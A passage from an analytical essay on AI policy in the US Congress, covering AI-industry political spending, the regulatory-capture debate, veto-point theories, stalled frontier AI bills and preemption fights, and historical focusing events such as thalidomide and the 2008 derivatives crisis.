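| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Republican |

AI groups put about $8 million behind the seven losing Republicans they supported. Crypto groups spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone and failed to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown, so most of the money the two industries spent on losing campaigns was crypto's. Democrats won eight of the nine races in the table, and Public First, which wants stricter rules, also backed one of the losing Republicans. The national swing towards the Democrats explains these results better than candidates' positions on AI. South Carolina is a partial exception, because Graham's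 opponent, Annie Andrews, used the issue to attack Graham as "Data Center Darline".

The super PACs describe their records more favourably. Fairshake, the main crypto network, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White counted wins in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and in 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future can also claim many winners, because it put most of its roughly $10 million in general election spending into safe seats. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although Anthropic is part of that industry and Public First's side lost the most expensive race. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

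Money spent in safe seats won't change who wins, but it may make the winner more willing to take a meeting, as Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests. After Fairshake took credit for removing Brown from the Senate in 2024, legislators had reason to fear the same treatment. Brown has now returned despite even heavier spending, so a member considering a strict AI bill probably has less reason to be afraid.

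### Companies that ask for rules

The theory that business lobbying decides policy works best when the companies in an industry want the same thing. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, which makes the request more credible. But the letter represented only the employees who signed it, and it asked for work on tools rather than a particular law.

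Their bosses followed in September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. It also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

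In the Bores race, the larger sum came from the side that wants more rules. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". A company can also be divided internally, as when Brockman was funding a network that wants light regulation while Altman, his company's chief executive, was endorsing a slowdown.

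If laws pass when companies can't unite against them, this split should have improved the chances of an AI law, but none had passed by early December. Two months is a short time in Congress, and the president and the Speaker were still opposed. But the delay suggests that the consent of some leading companies is not enough to get a law passed.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025, calling its warnings about AI "fear-mongering". The idea behind the charge is respectable. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A mandatory $10 million safety test, for example, would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue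 but might force a small rival to give up.

In September, chatbot subscribers made a related accusation in a lawsuit, alleging that the company leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. If every company slowed down, they could all save money, just as they would under a price-fixing agreement.

Amodei answered the 2025 accusation by saying that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that the company had supported exempting small developers from AI rules. The November proposals also apply only to frontier companies, so they wouldn't affect a startup that isn't training a frontier model. A startup that is training one would already be spending so much on computing that a $10 million test would add little to its costs.

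This is a better answer to the claim about small startups than to the claim about future rivals. A rule that applies only at the frontier still makes it harder to join the few companies already there, especially for developers that publish their models for anyone to use and can't withdraw them later. Government power to block training would also benefit any company that expected officials to trust it more than its competitors. But Anthropic would be among the first companies such a power could stop.

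Both sides could be right about motives, because a company can believe that AI is dangerous and also expect to profit from the rules it proposes. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. The public might still benefit from rules that a company profits from, so a company's interest in a law doesn't show that the law is bad.

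Support is more likely to be sincere when the supporter gives something up. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That is a sacrifice in a race, but the company chose the length of the delay and can end it. Backing a law that an agency could enforce against Anthropic would be a stronger commitment.

The frontier AI bills are a better test. A company that backs the Obernolte and Trahan bill only if it preempts state laws may mainly want to escape those laws. A company that also backs Trahan's revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place, would give up that benefit. Lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but not its position on them. To compare its public statements with its private requests, outsiders would need its letters to committees, its proposed amendments and the positions of its trade associations.

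Consistency over time also matters. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later, under a new president who opposed such rules, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Altman may have had good reasons to change position, but a legislator weighing the September calls would want to know whether they would hold if the politics changed again. Hall and Deardorff's theory also suggests that a company that wants a bill to pass should be lending its lobbyists' time to the bill's sponsors, and congressional aides would know whether it is.

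## The case that Congress blocks what many members want

Even a bill with skilled lobbyists and no organised opponents can fail. The phone companies' tax cut passed the House with only two votes against, then ran out of time in the Senate. Some political scientists conclude that the rules of Congress explain such failures better than money or opinion does, because a federal law needs the agreement of so many people that most proposals fail, whoever wants them. This would explain why Congress has passed neither the safety rules that many insiders favour nor the preemption of state AI laws that President Trump wants.

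### How a minority can hold off a majority

Keith Krehbiel set out a leading version of this theory in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). The 100 senators can be ranked from senator 1, who wants the loosest AI rules, to senator 100, who wants the strictest. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so a bill that tightens the rules needs everyone from senator 41 upwards. If the president vetoes it, an override takes 67 votes, so the bill needs everyone from senator 34 upwards. Krehbiel calls the legislators at these positions "pivots" because their votes decide whether a bill passes.

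Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10, the current rules are at 2, and senators vote for any bill that is closer to what they want than the current rules are. Senators in the middle want 6, senator 41 wants 3, and senator 34 wants 2. If a simple majority were enough, the Senate would move the rules to 6. But the bill also needs senator 41, who would reject anything above 4 because it is further from 3 than the current rules are, so the majority has to settle for slightly less than 4. If the president would veto any tightening, the bill also needs senator 34, who wants no change, and nothing passes. In this example, the rules stay at 2 even though most senators want them stricter and none has misread the voters or taken a donation.

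George Tsebelis compared political systems in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that has to agree before policy can change, such as the House, the Senate or the president. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and their views move apart. But an extra veto player whose views lie between those of the others makes no difference, since it will accept any deal that they accept. Knowing who controls each institution with a veto is therefore more useful than counting those institutions. Tsebelis found that West European governments whose coalition parties had views further apart passed fewer significant labour laws in the 1980s. This fits the theory, although those countries differed in other ways too.

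Krehbiel's model leaves out party leaders and committees, and most AI bills have stalled with them, long before reaching a vote that required 60 senators. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that leaders of the House majority keep a bill off the floor if most of their party opposes it, even when the whole House would pass it.

A bill that congressional leaders block can still have wide support. House leaders resisted a bill to release files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein until a majority of members signed a petition to force a vote. Trump dropped his opposition shortly before the vote in November 2025, and the bill passed 427 to 1. Some members probably voted yes only because they could no longer avoid the issue. No frontier AI bill has had a floor vote, so nobody knows whether a majority would support one.

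### Six steps and 150 bills

A bill typically has to get through a House committee, the House floor, a Senate committee and the Senate floor. The two chambers then have to agree on the same text, and the president has to sign it. If a bill has an 80% chance at each of these six steps, its chance of becoming law is about 26% (0.8⁶). At 90% a step, the chance is about 53%.

This calculation works only if 80% is a bill's chance of passing each step once it has passed the earlier ones. In practice, the steps affect one another. The same party leaders influence both the House committee and the House floor, so a bill they let through one will probably get through the other. If a single decision settled all six steps, the overall chance would be 80%. Passing one step can also make another harder, as when an amendment that wins over the House loses votes in the Senate. Some members may vote for a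 bill they dislike because they expect the other chamber to stop it.

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin's *From Proposals to Enactment* tracked 150 AI bills introduced in Congress from 2017 to August 2025. Of these, 89 stalled in committee, 26 received no action after introduction, 14 expired, and 13 reached the list of bills awaiting a floor vote but got no further. Three passed, none of them on AI safety, and Congress voted one down.

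The researchers defined an "action rate" as the share of bills that either passed or lost a vote, and reported 4.23% for AI bills and 6.25% for all bills. The AI figure doesn't match their counts, because four bills out of 150 is 2.7%, and the outcomes they list add up to only 146. On either figure, though, AI bills are not very unusual, and they fail mostly because nearly all bills do. At the rate for all bills, about nine of the 150 would have passed or lost a vote, so AI fell short by between three and five bills. Chance could explain much of that gap, and the bills from 2025 still had more than a year left.

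States enacted 7% of the AI bills that their legislators introduced in 2023 (14 of 191), according to figures that Hatz and colleagues cite, compared with 2% of the federal bills. The higher rate fits the veto-point explanation, because most state legislatures have no 60% rule, but many state bills also dealt with smaller matters.

Counting bills one by one misses some successes, because Congress often puts a small bill inside a large one that it has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research, became law that way at the start of 2021, although the original bill never passed on its own. A count also doesn't show whether a committee chair blocked a bill or hardly anyone wanted it. A follow-up paper, *Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, links stalled bills to committee inaction, but members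 introduce many bills mainly to show where they stand.

The study's most surprising result is that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. Khan and colleagues suggest that broad coalitions prolong debate. A simpler explanation is that a bill stuck in committee has more time to collect sponsors. The result may also not be statistically significant. The researchers tested 12 features and planned to correct for the number of tests, which would normally require a p-value below about 0.004. The p-value for this result was 0.027, which is too high unless they had already adjusted it. Given both problems, the result is no reason for sponsors of an AI bill to avoid finding allies.

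### From a promise to a stalled bill

In June 2023 Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, promised "exceedingly ambitious" bipartisan legislation on AI, as Jalonick (2023) reported for the Associated Press. That September Hawley and Blumenthal published a stricter outline that would have required developers of the most advanced models to get a licence. Schumer worked with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, and held closed forums with company leaders, researchers and campaigners. Heinrich said the Senate would need something that 60 members could support, according to The New Republic's *Congress Is Racing to Catch Up With Artificial Intelligence*.

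The group's road map of May 2024 contained no bill. It asked the Senate's committees, which already shared responsibility for AI, to write the laws. Critics said it paid too little attention to harms that AI was already causing. Nik Marda of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, noted that it mentioned "bias" as often as "space debris", according to Digital Arizona News' *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead*.

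Unfinished bills die when a Congress ends, so sponsors have to reintroduce them every two years. A bipartisan Senate bill to create a safety review office for frontier models died this way in January 2025. Its lead sponsor, the Republican Mitt Romney, retired from the Senate, and in February *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) listed it among bills that nobody had scheduled for reintroduction.

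The mood had also changed by then. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts a Senate hearing in May 2023, where senators discussed licences and audits, with one in May 2025 called "Winning the AI Race". R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, welcomed the change. The number of veto points had not changed, but Cruz, whose views were very different from Cantwell's, had taken over one of them, the Commerce Committee, from her in January 2025. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, he regarded even testing regimes as unnecessary at best.

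In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers put their most advanced systems through a federal evaluation programme before release. A year later they were still asking for a vote on it.

The House's main effort began in June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports criticism from both sides. A commission of House Democrats said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of labour unions, opposed its preemption of state laws. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Ted Lieu, a leader of the Democratic commission, agreed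 with Trahan that the matter was urgent but said, "In Congress, you have to build a consensus."

The sponsors revised their draft and, with two more members from each party, introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Representative Obernolte's office, 2026). Developers would have to report serious incidents, such as a loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A new under secretary of commerce would license outside organisations to check the developers' work (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, Representative Trahan's office, 2026). Some critics of the June draft came to support the new bill, and one called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date. According to an August opinion article in Fortune (2026), Washington was getting closer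 to a federal framework every day.

In September the Energy and Commerce chair said the bill would not advance (Faisal, 2026, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*). The Senate talks between Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar had also stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz, who now wanted to move forward, said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill".

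Cruz's remark counts against the theory that rules are the problem. Klobuchar sits on the committee Cruz chairs, so no rival chair or party leader had to approve their text. They hadn't agreed on one. Others who wanted to act were also moving further apart. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that House Democrats who asked Speaker Johnson to delay the autumn recess conceded that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI. If 70% of members want a law but split evenly among three incompatible versions, each version has about 23% support and would fail even without a veto point.

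### Committees that want the same bill

According to Faisal, the New York Times reported in late November that fights between committees over jurisdiction were slowing bipartisan work on AI. Several committees in each chamber have a claim to the subject, and their leaders compete for credit and control. A year earlier, the lobbying firm BGR's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) had already found almost every committee holding hearings and introducing bills on AI.

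Overlapping committee jurisdictions can stop a bill even when every chair supports regulation in principle. A chair who expects to write the law has little reason to help a rival's version, and a bill that goes to three committees can stall in any of them. Scalise's response to the June draft looks like an example, since Obernolte's subcommittee belongs to the Science Committee and not to Energy and Commerce. But Faisal goes too far in concluding that jurisdiction, and not policy, blocks a law, because the same article lists real disagreements over mandatory testing and state laws.

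In September, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a Senate select committee on AI with the power to summon executives and obtain their records. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates for majority leader to consider one too, in a letter published on 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). His version would "complement" the existing committees rather than replace them. It could give AI a permanent staff in Congress, much as the Office of Technology Assessment once did for technology, but it would not remove any of the points at which a bill can be blocked.

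Congress rarely takes power away from its committees. In 2004 the commission on the 11 September attacks found that 88 committees and subcommittees had some authority over homeland security, and urged Congress to give that authority to one committee in each chamber. Both chambers created or strengthened a main committee, but dozens of others kept theirs.

### State laws and the price of a deal

The recurring dispute is over preemption. Supporters say a company can't follow 50 sets of rules, an argument Sam Altman made to senators in 2025. Opponents say Congress should not cancel the only AI rules in force and put little in their place. *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025) adapts an open letter that makes this case, signed by state legislators from Virginia, Minnesota, Colorado and other states.

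In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to their budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate rather than 60 votes. But on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* calls the vote a rebuke led by Cantwell and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn.

That vote exaggerates the opposition. Blackburn had negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz but then backed out, which left him without enough votes. Once defeat was certain, Cruz and other supporters of preemption also voted to remove the clause. The result shows that this version lacked a majority, but it doesn't show that 99 senators would reject every other version.

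Republicans tried again in December to preempt state AI laws through the defence bill, until Scalise admitted that it "wasn't the best place" to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

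In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override state laws while keeping some safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, admitted that "we have a big challenge ahead of us" (*The bull and bear cases for AI framework*, 2026, posted by Representative Lieu's office). Republicans were also divided. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told Raw Story that even those who accepted some preemption could not agree how far it should go (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026).

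The dispute is hard to settle partly because states keep legislating if talks fail, so Democrats who like the state laws lose little by refusing a weak federal bill. Many companies and Republicans want a federal bill mainly because it would override those laws. A bill therefore loses Democratic support if it includes broad preemption and Republican support if it leaves it out.

The proposals have nevertheless become narrower. The 2025 moratorium covered most state AI regulation for ten years. The June 2026 draft cut this to three years and did not override state laws on the use of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill narrowed preemption again, and its latest revision leaves stronger state laws in place. These concessions might eventually satisfy Democrats, but they give up part of what companies and Republicans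 wanted.

### The same fight over privacy, and the one AI law that passed

Data privacy bills have failed in Congress despite support from both parties. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, a level of agreement that no frontier AI bill has come near. It never reached the floor. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would weaken California's privacy law, and Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement too weak. In 2024 Cantwell wrote a new bill with the Republican chair of the House committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers. House Republican leaders opposed it, and the committee cancelled its vote minutes before the meeting was due to start. R Street attributes the failure of privacy legislation mainly to disputes over preemption and over who may sue whom, and expects the same disputes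 to hinder AI bills.

Driverless cars caused a similar dispute, except that the industry was asking for a federal law. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017 without a recorded vote. It would have let companies put more driverless cars on the road and stopped states from regulating their design. A few Democratic senators blocked the Senate version, saying it did too little for safety and limited people's right to sue. Congress has still not passed a general law on driverless cars. *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), by two supporters of the bills, argues that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, so the delay led to more deaths. Whether it did depends on how many more cars the law would have put on the road, which nobody knows, but the article is right that blocking a bill can also be risky.

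The dispute over children's online safety was mostly about free speech. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made platforms take reasonable steps to protect minors from harms such as bullying and eating disorders. House Republican leaders feared that platforms would censor lawful speech, and never brought the bill to a vote in that Congress. Courts can also block a law after it passes. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) notes that many state laws on children's online safety have run into First Amendment challenges, which could also threaten a new bill from Cruz and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz on children's use of chatbots.

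| Bill | How far it got | Who stopped it | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act (2017) | Passed the House | Democratic senators | Safety, state powers, lawsuits |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Cleared a House committee, 53–2 | The Speaker and a Senate chair | Preemption, lawsuits |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | Cleared a House subcommittee | House Republican leaders | Preemption, lawsuits |
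| Kids Online Safety Act (2024) | Passed the Senate, 91–3 | House Republican leaders | Free speech |
| Take It Down Act (2025) | Became law | Nobody | Little dispute in Congress |

These cases support the veto-point explanation better than the AI bills do, because the privacy and children's bills passed one stage with more than 90% of the recorded vote but failed at another. Both parties blocked bills, including rules the industry wanted and rules it feared.

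The Take It Down Act passed because nobody with the power to block it wanted to. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Teenage victims spoke publicly about their experiences, Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and large platforms supported it. The bill also left state laws on the subject in place. The Senate passed it without objection, and the House passed it 409 to 2. Digital rights groups warned that people would misuse the removal process to take down lawful posts, but few members shared that concern.

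Its lead sponsors were Cruz and Klobuchar, who could not agree on an AI safety bill a year later. They clearly can work together, and the path through Congress was the same. The subject was different, and members agreed on who the victims of fake nude images were and what to do for them.

A narrow subject helps a bill pass but doesn't guarantee it. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them. The Senate passed one version in 2024 and another in January 2026, but the later one was still pending in the House in June, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

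### What changes in January 2027

Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to Hickenlooper's letter. They will also choose the committee chairs and control the House floor, which removes the veto points where the 2026 bills died. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats were already debating how to set guardrails quickly. Lieu's commission has promised the party's House leader a framework by the end of the year.

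With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill. They would need 11 to override a veto, along with two-thirds of the House. Some Democrats may want to abolish the 60-vote rule, which they could do with a simple majority. But Krehbiel's model suggests this would achieve little for a bill Trump rejects, because overriding his veto would still take 67 Senate votes.

Congress can override a veto, though it rarely does. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Congress overrode the veto within ten days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. A defence bill has far more supporters than an AI bill, so adding AI rules to one may be the most realistic way to get them past a veto.

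David Mayhew found in *Divided We Govern* (1991) that between 1946 and 1990 Congress passed almost as many major laws when the parties shared power as when one party held the presidency and both chambers. The parties are much further apart now, so his finding may be a poor guide. But Trump has asked Congress for an AI law, as long as it overrides state laws. Democrats could offer some preemption in exchange for mandatory testing, so preemption is a possible basis for a deal as well as the main obstacle to one.

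### Acting without Congress

Presidents can avoid most of these veto points by acting alone. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, as *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes. In *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* (2024), Turner Lee and Malamud warned that without action by Congress, such policies might be unenforceable and might last only until the next president. Trump repealed the order in 2025.

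Trump's own administration then moved some way back towards oversight. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Congress wrote the export control laws mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, not to decide which products are safe for Americans. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice.

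This took a frontier model off the market within days, which no AI bill in Congress has done. Executive action can partly replace a law if the aim is only to stop a dangerous release. But no statute defines when a model is too dangerous, so companies can't know in advance what will make the government intervene, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to the technology news site The Information. An order also can't create a permanent agency with its own budget or give people harmed by AI a new right to sue.

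The veto points that hinder legislation also protect executive action. William Howell argued in *Power without Persuasion* (2003) that presidents can change policy first and rely on a divided Congress not to overturn it. Democrats who dislike the June framework would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority to replace it.

It is less clear whether executive action reduces the pressure for a law. Party leaders who don't want a vote can point to the framework and say the government is already dealing with the problem. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of Americans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed between the spring and the summer, around the time of the order. Many of them had probably never heard of the order. Members of Congress also kept writing bills. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft within days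 of the order, and the FRONTIER Act followed in July.

The order may have made a statute more appealing to the companies, because a developer that might have to withdraw its best model at short notice has good reason to want the conditions written into law. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that Altman was visiting congressional leaders in June with proposals that included mandatory review of models, and that he thought policymakers could reconcile them with Trump's order. Senator Cantwell was less hopeful, and began her answer with "It's June" when asked whether Congress could pass something before the end of the year.

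## Whether a disaster turns concern into law

Senator Mark Warner explained the delay on AI by saying that Congress does nothing until it has a "holy heck moment". The Associated Press article that quoted him, carried by ABC News, gives two examples. In 2008 George W. Bush's administration worked with congressional Democrats to put money into the collapsing financial system, and during the COVID-19 pandemic Donald Trump's administration worked with them to stabilise the economy. Both responses consisted largely of spending, and binding rules are harder to pass because the companies they restrict have a reason to resist.

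Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 without a single great disaster, so Warner's remark is wrong if taken literally. It is more plausible as the weaker claim that a disaster can lead Congress to pass a law many insiders already want.

### What gives an event its force

The political scientist Thomas Birkland did much of the standard research on focusing events, including *After Disaster*, which compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) repeats his definition of a "potential" focusing event. It is a sudden, fairly rare event that harms an identifiable place or group, or suggests future harm to one, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time. Birkland calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how large its political effect will be.

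Most disasters get some attention, but many get nothing more. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event seldom opens a policy window, and that windows tend to open after people have seen the same problem several times. Slow crises don't fit the definition well. COVID-19 dominated Congress's agenda, but it built up over weeks, and experts had expected a pandemic.

Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, describes the aftermath of a disaster as a contest over timing. People who want change say that existing policy failed and offer a solution they already favoured. Their opponents try to slow the debate until alarm fades and people start to notice what the solution would cost.

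The harm also has to be visible. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the Alaskan coast, and television showed oil-covered birds in a famous wilderness. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill. In the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, a reactor's fuel partly melted, but there was no visible damage and, by most accounts, nobody died. Birkland found that the nuclear industry was more eager to discuss its accident before Congress than the oil industry was to discuss the spill. The nuclear industry argued that the accident was really a success because the backup systems had worked.

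The 2019 paper argues that a disaster often multiplies the explanations for a problem, whereas Birkland used to think it made the causes clearer. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of money for school programmes. Congress passed harsher penalties and more money for school security, the measures it could most easily agree on. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years.

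### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961. He mainly wanted to lower prices by weakening drug patents, but the bill would also have made companies prove that their drugs worked, whereas existing law required them to prove only safety. Drug companies and the American Medical Association opposed the bill.

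The White House gave Kefauver's drug bill little help at first. In the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974), an oral history, Cohen, who managed health legislation for President John F. Kennedy, recalls being told to work out a compromise with Kefauver on patents. He refused to do it without a direct order, because a deal with Kefauver would not win a single extra vote. He instead negotiated 12 amendments with a lawyer for the drug companies and staff of the senators who opposed the bill. Nobody had invited Kefauver, and in a speech on the Senate floor in June 1962 he denounced the "secret meeting". Cohen's interviewer, the historian Richard McFadyen, said the amendments had "sort of gutted the bill", and Cohen did not object.

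Meanwhile, doctors had discovered that thalidomide, a sedative sold in more than 40 countries, caused severe birth defects when women took it during pregnancy. Thousands of babies were born with missing or shortened limbs. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961. It had never gone on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept asking for better evidence that it was safe.

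The thalidomide disaster became a focusing event in Washington when people with a bill to pass publicized it. American newspapers paid it little attention until July 1962, eight months after the German withdrawal. Kefauver's staff then gave the story of Kelsey's resistance to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page, according to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Americans soon learned that the company applying to sell thalidomide had already supplied it to more than 1,200 doctors for supposed trials. About 20,000 patients had received it, at least 207 of them pregnant, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

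The law followed quickly. The Congressional Record (1962) shows that the Judiciary Committee sent its compromise bill to the Senate on 19 July. Kennedy proposed seven more amendments in early August, and the committee voted unanimously for a stronger text on 20 August. The House approved the final version by 347 votes to 0 on 4 October, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress*, and Kennedy signed it six days later. Companies now had to prove that a new drug worked and wait for the FDA to approve it. Under the old law, a drug could go on sale if the agency didn't object in time.

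Cohen's account is more convincing than Time's *Medicine* (1962), which credited the "national shock" for the law rather than Kefauver's three years of investigation. The scandal guaranteed that some bill would pass, but that bill could have done little more than condemn thalidomide. Most of the law's text came from the earlier negotiations.

The law's content supports Cohen. Its best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The scandal also failed to revive the provisions Kefauver cared about most, which were meant to increase price competition. *Orphans in the Market* notes that most of these were gone by the time the bill passed.

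### Derivatives and the 2008 crisis

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower will default. Banks sell many derivatives "over the counter", directly to a customer rather than on an exchange. By 1997 these contracts covered assets worth an estimated $28 trillion, according to Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss*, and no regulator could see who owed what to whom.

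Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), thought this was dangerous. On 7 May 1998 the agency published a list of questions about whether the market needed rules. The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, the chief securities regulator, expressed "grave concerns" in a joint statement, as POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* recounts. They then asked Congress to stop the CFTC. In July, Born urged senators to consider that request "very carefully" (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998).

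Within months, Born had a crisis to point to. In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge positions in derivatives, came close to collapse, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue by private banks. On 1 October, Born told Congress that the episode showed "an immediate and pressing need" to look for gaps in regulation (CFTC, 1998). Congress instead barred the CFTC from acting for the rest of Born's term, and in 2000 it passed a law that kept most over-the-counter derivatives unregulated.

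The near-collapse met much of Birkland's definition, but the rescue worked and ordinary people suffered no visible losses. The economy was booming, banks were making large profits from derivatives, and the officials Congress trusted most on finance opposed new rules. The chairman of a U.S. Senate committee later said he had asked the regulators for a study in late 1998 partly because of the fund's near-collapse and partly because the CFTC might regulate derivatives on its own.

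Ten years later, in September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the government rescued the insurer AIG, which could not pay for the protection it had sold against defaults. Gary Gensler, then chair of the CFTC, told the official inquiry in 2010 that the crisis had many causes but that derivatives "played a central role". Born (2013) cites the inquiry's conclusion that decades of deregulation had left the financial system fragile, though Born was one of the commissioners who reached it.

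In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress* explains that the act requires companies to report all over-the-counter derivatives to data repositories, which make key market information public. Many standard contracts must also go through clearing houses, which collect collateral so that one failure is less likely to cause others.

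Born's 1998 document was a list of questions, so supporters of regulation had much less legislative text ready than Kefauver did. They could draw on some earlier attempts. At a joint hearing of the U.S. Congress after the crisis, one member recalled having proposed two amendments during the boom to regulate derivatives, both of which lost heavily. The Treasury did not send Congress a full draft on derivatives until August 2009, which is partly why the law took 22 months.

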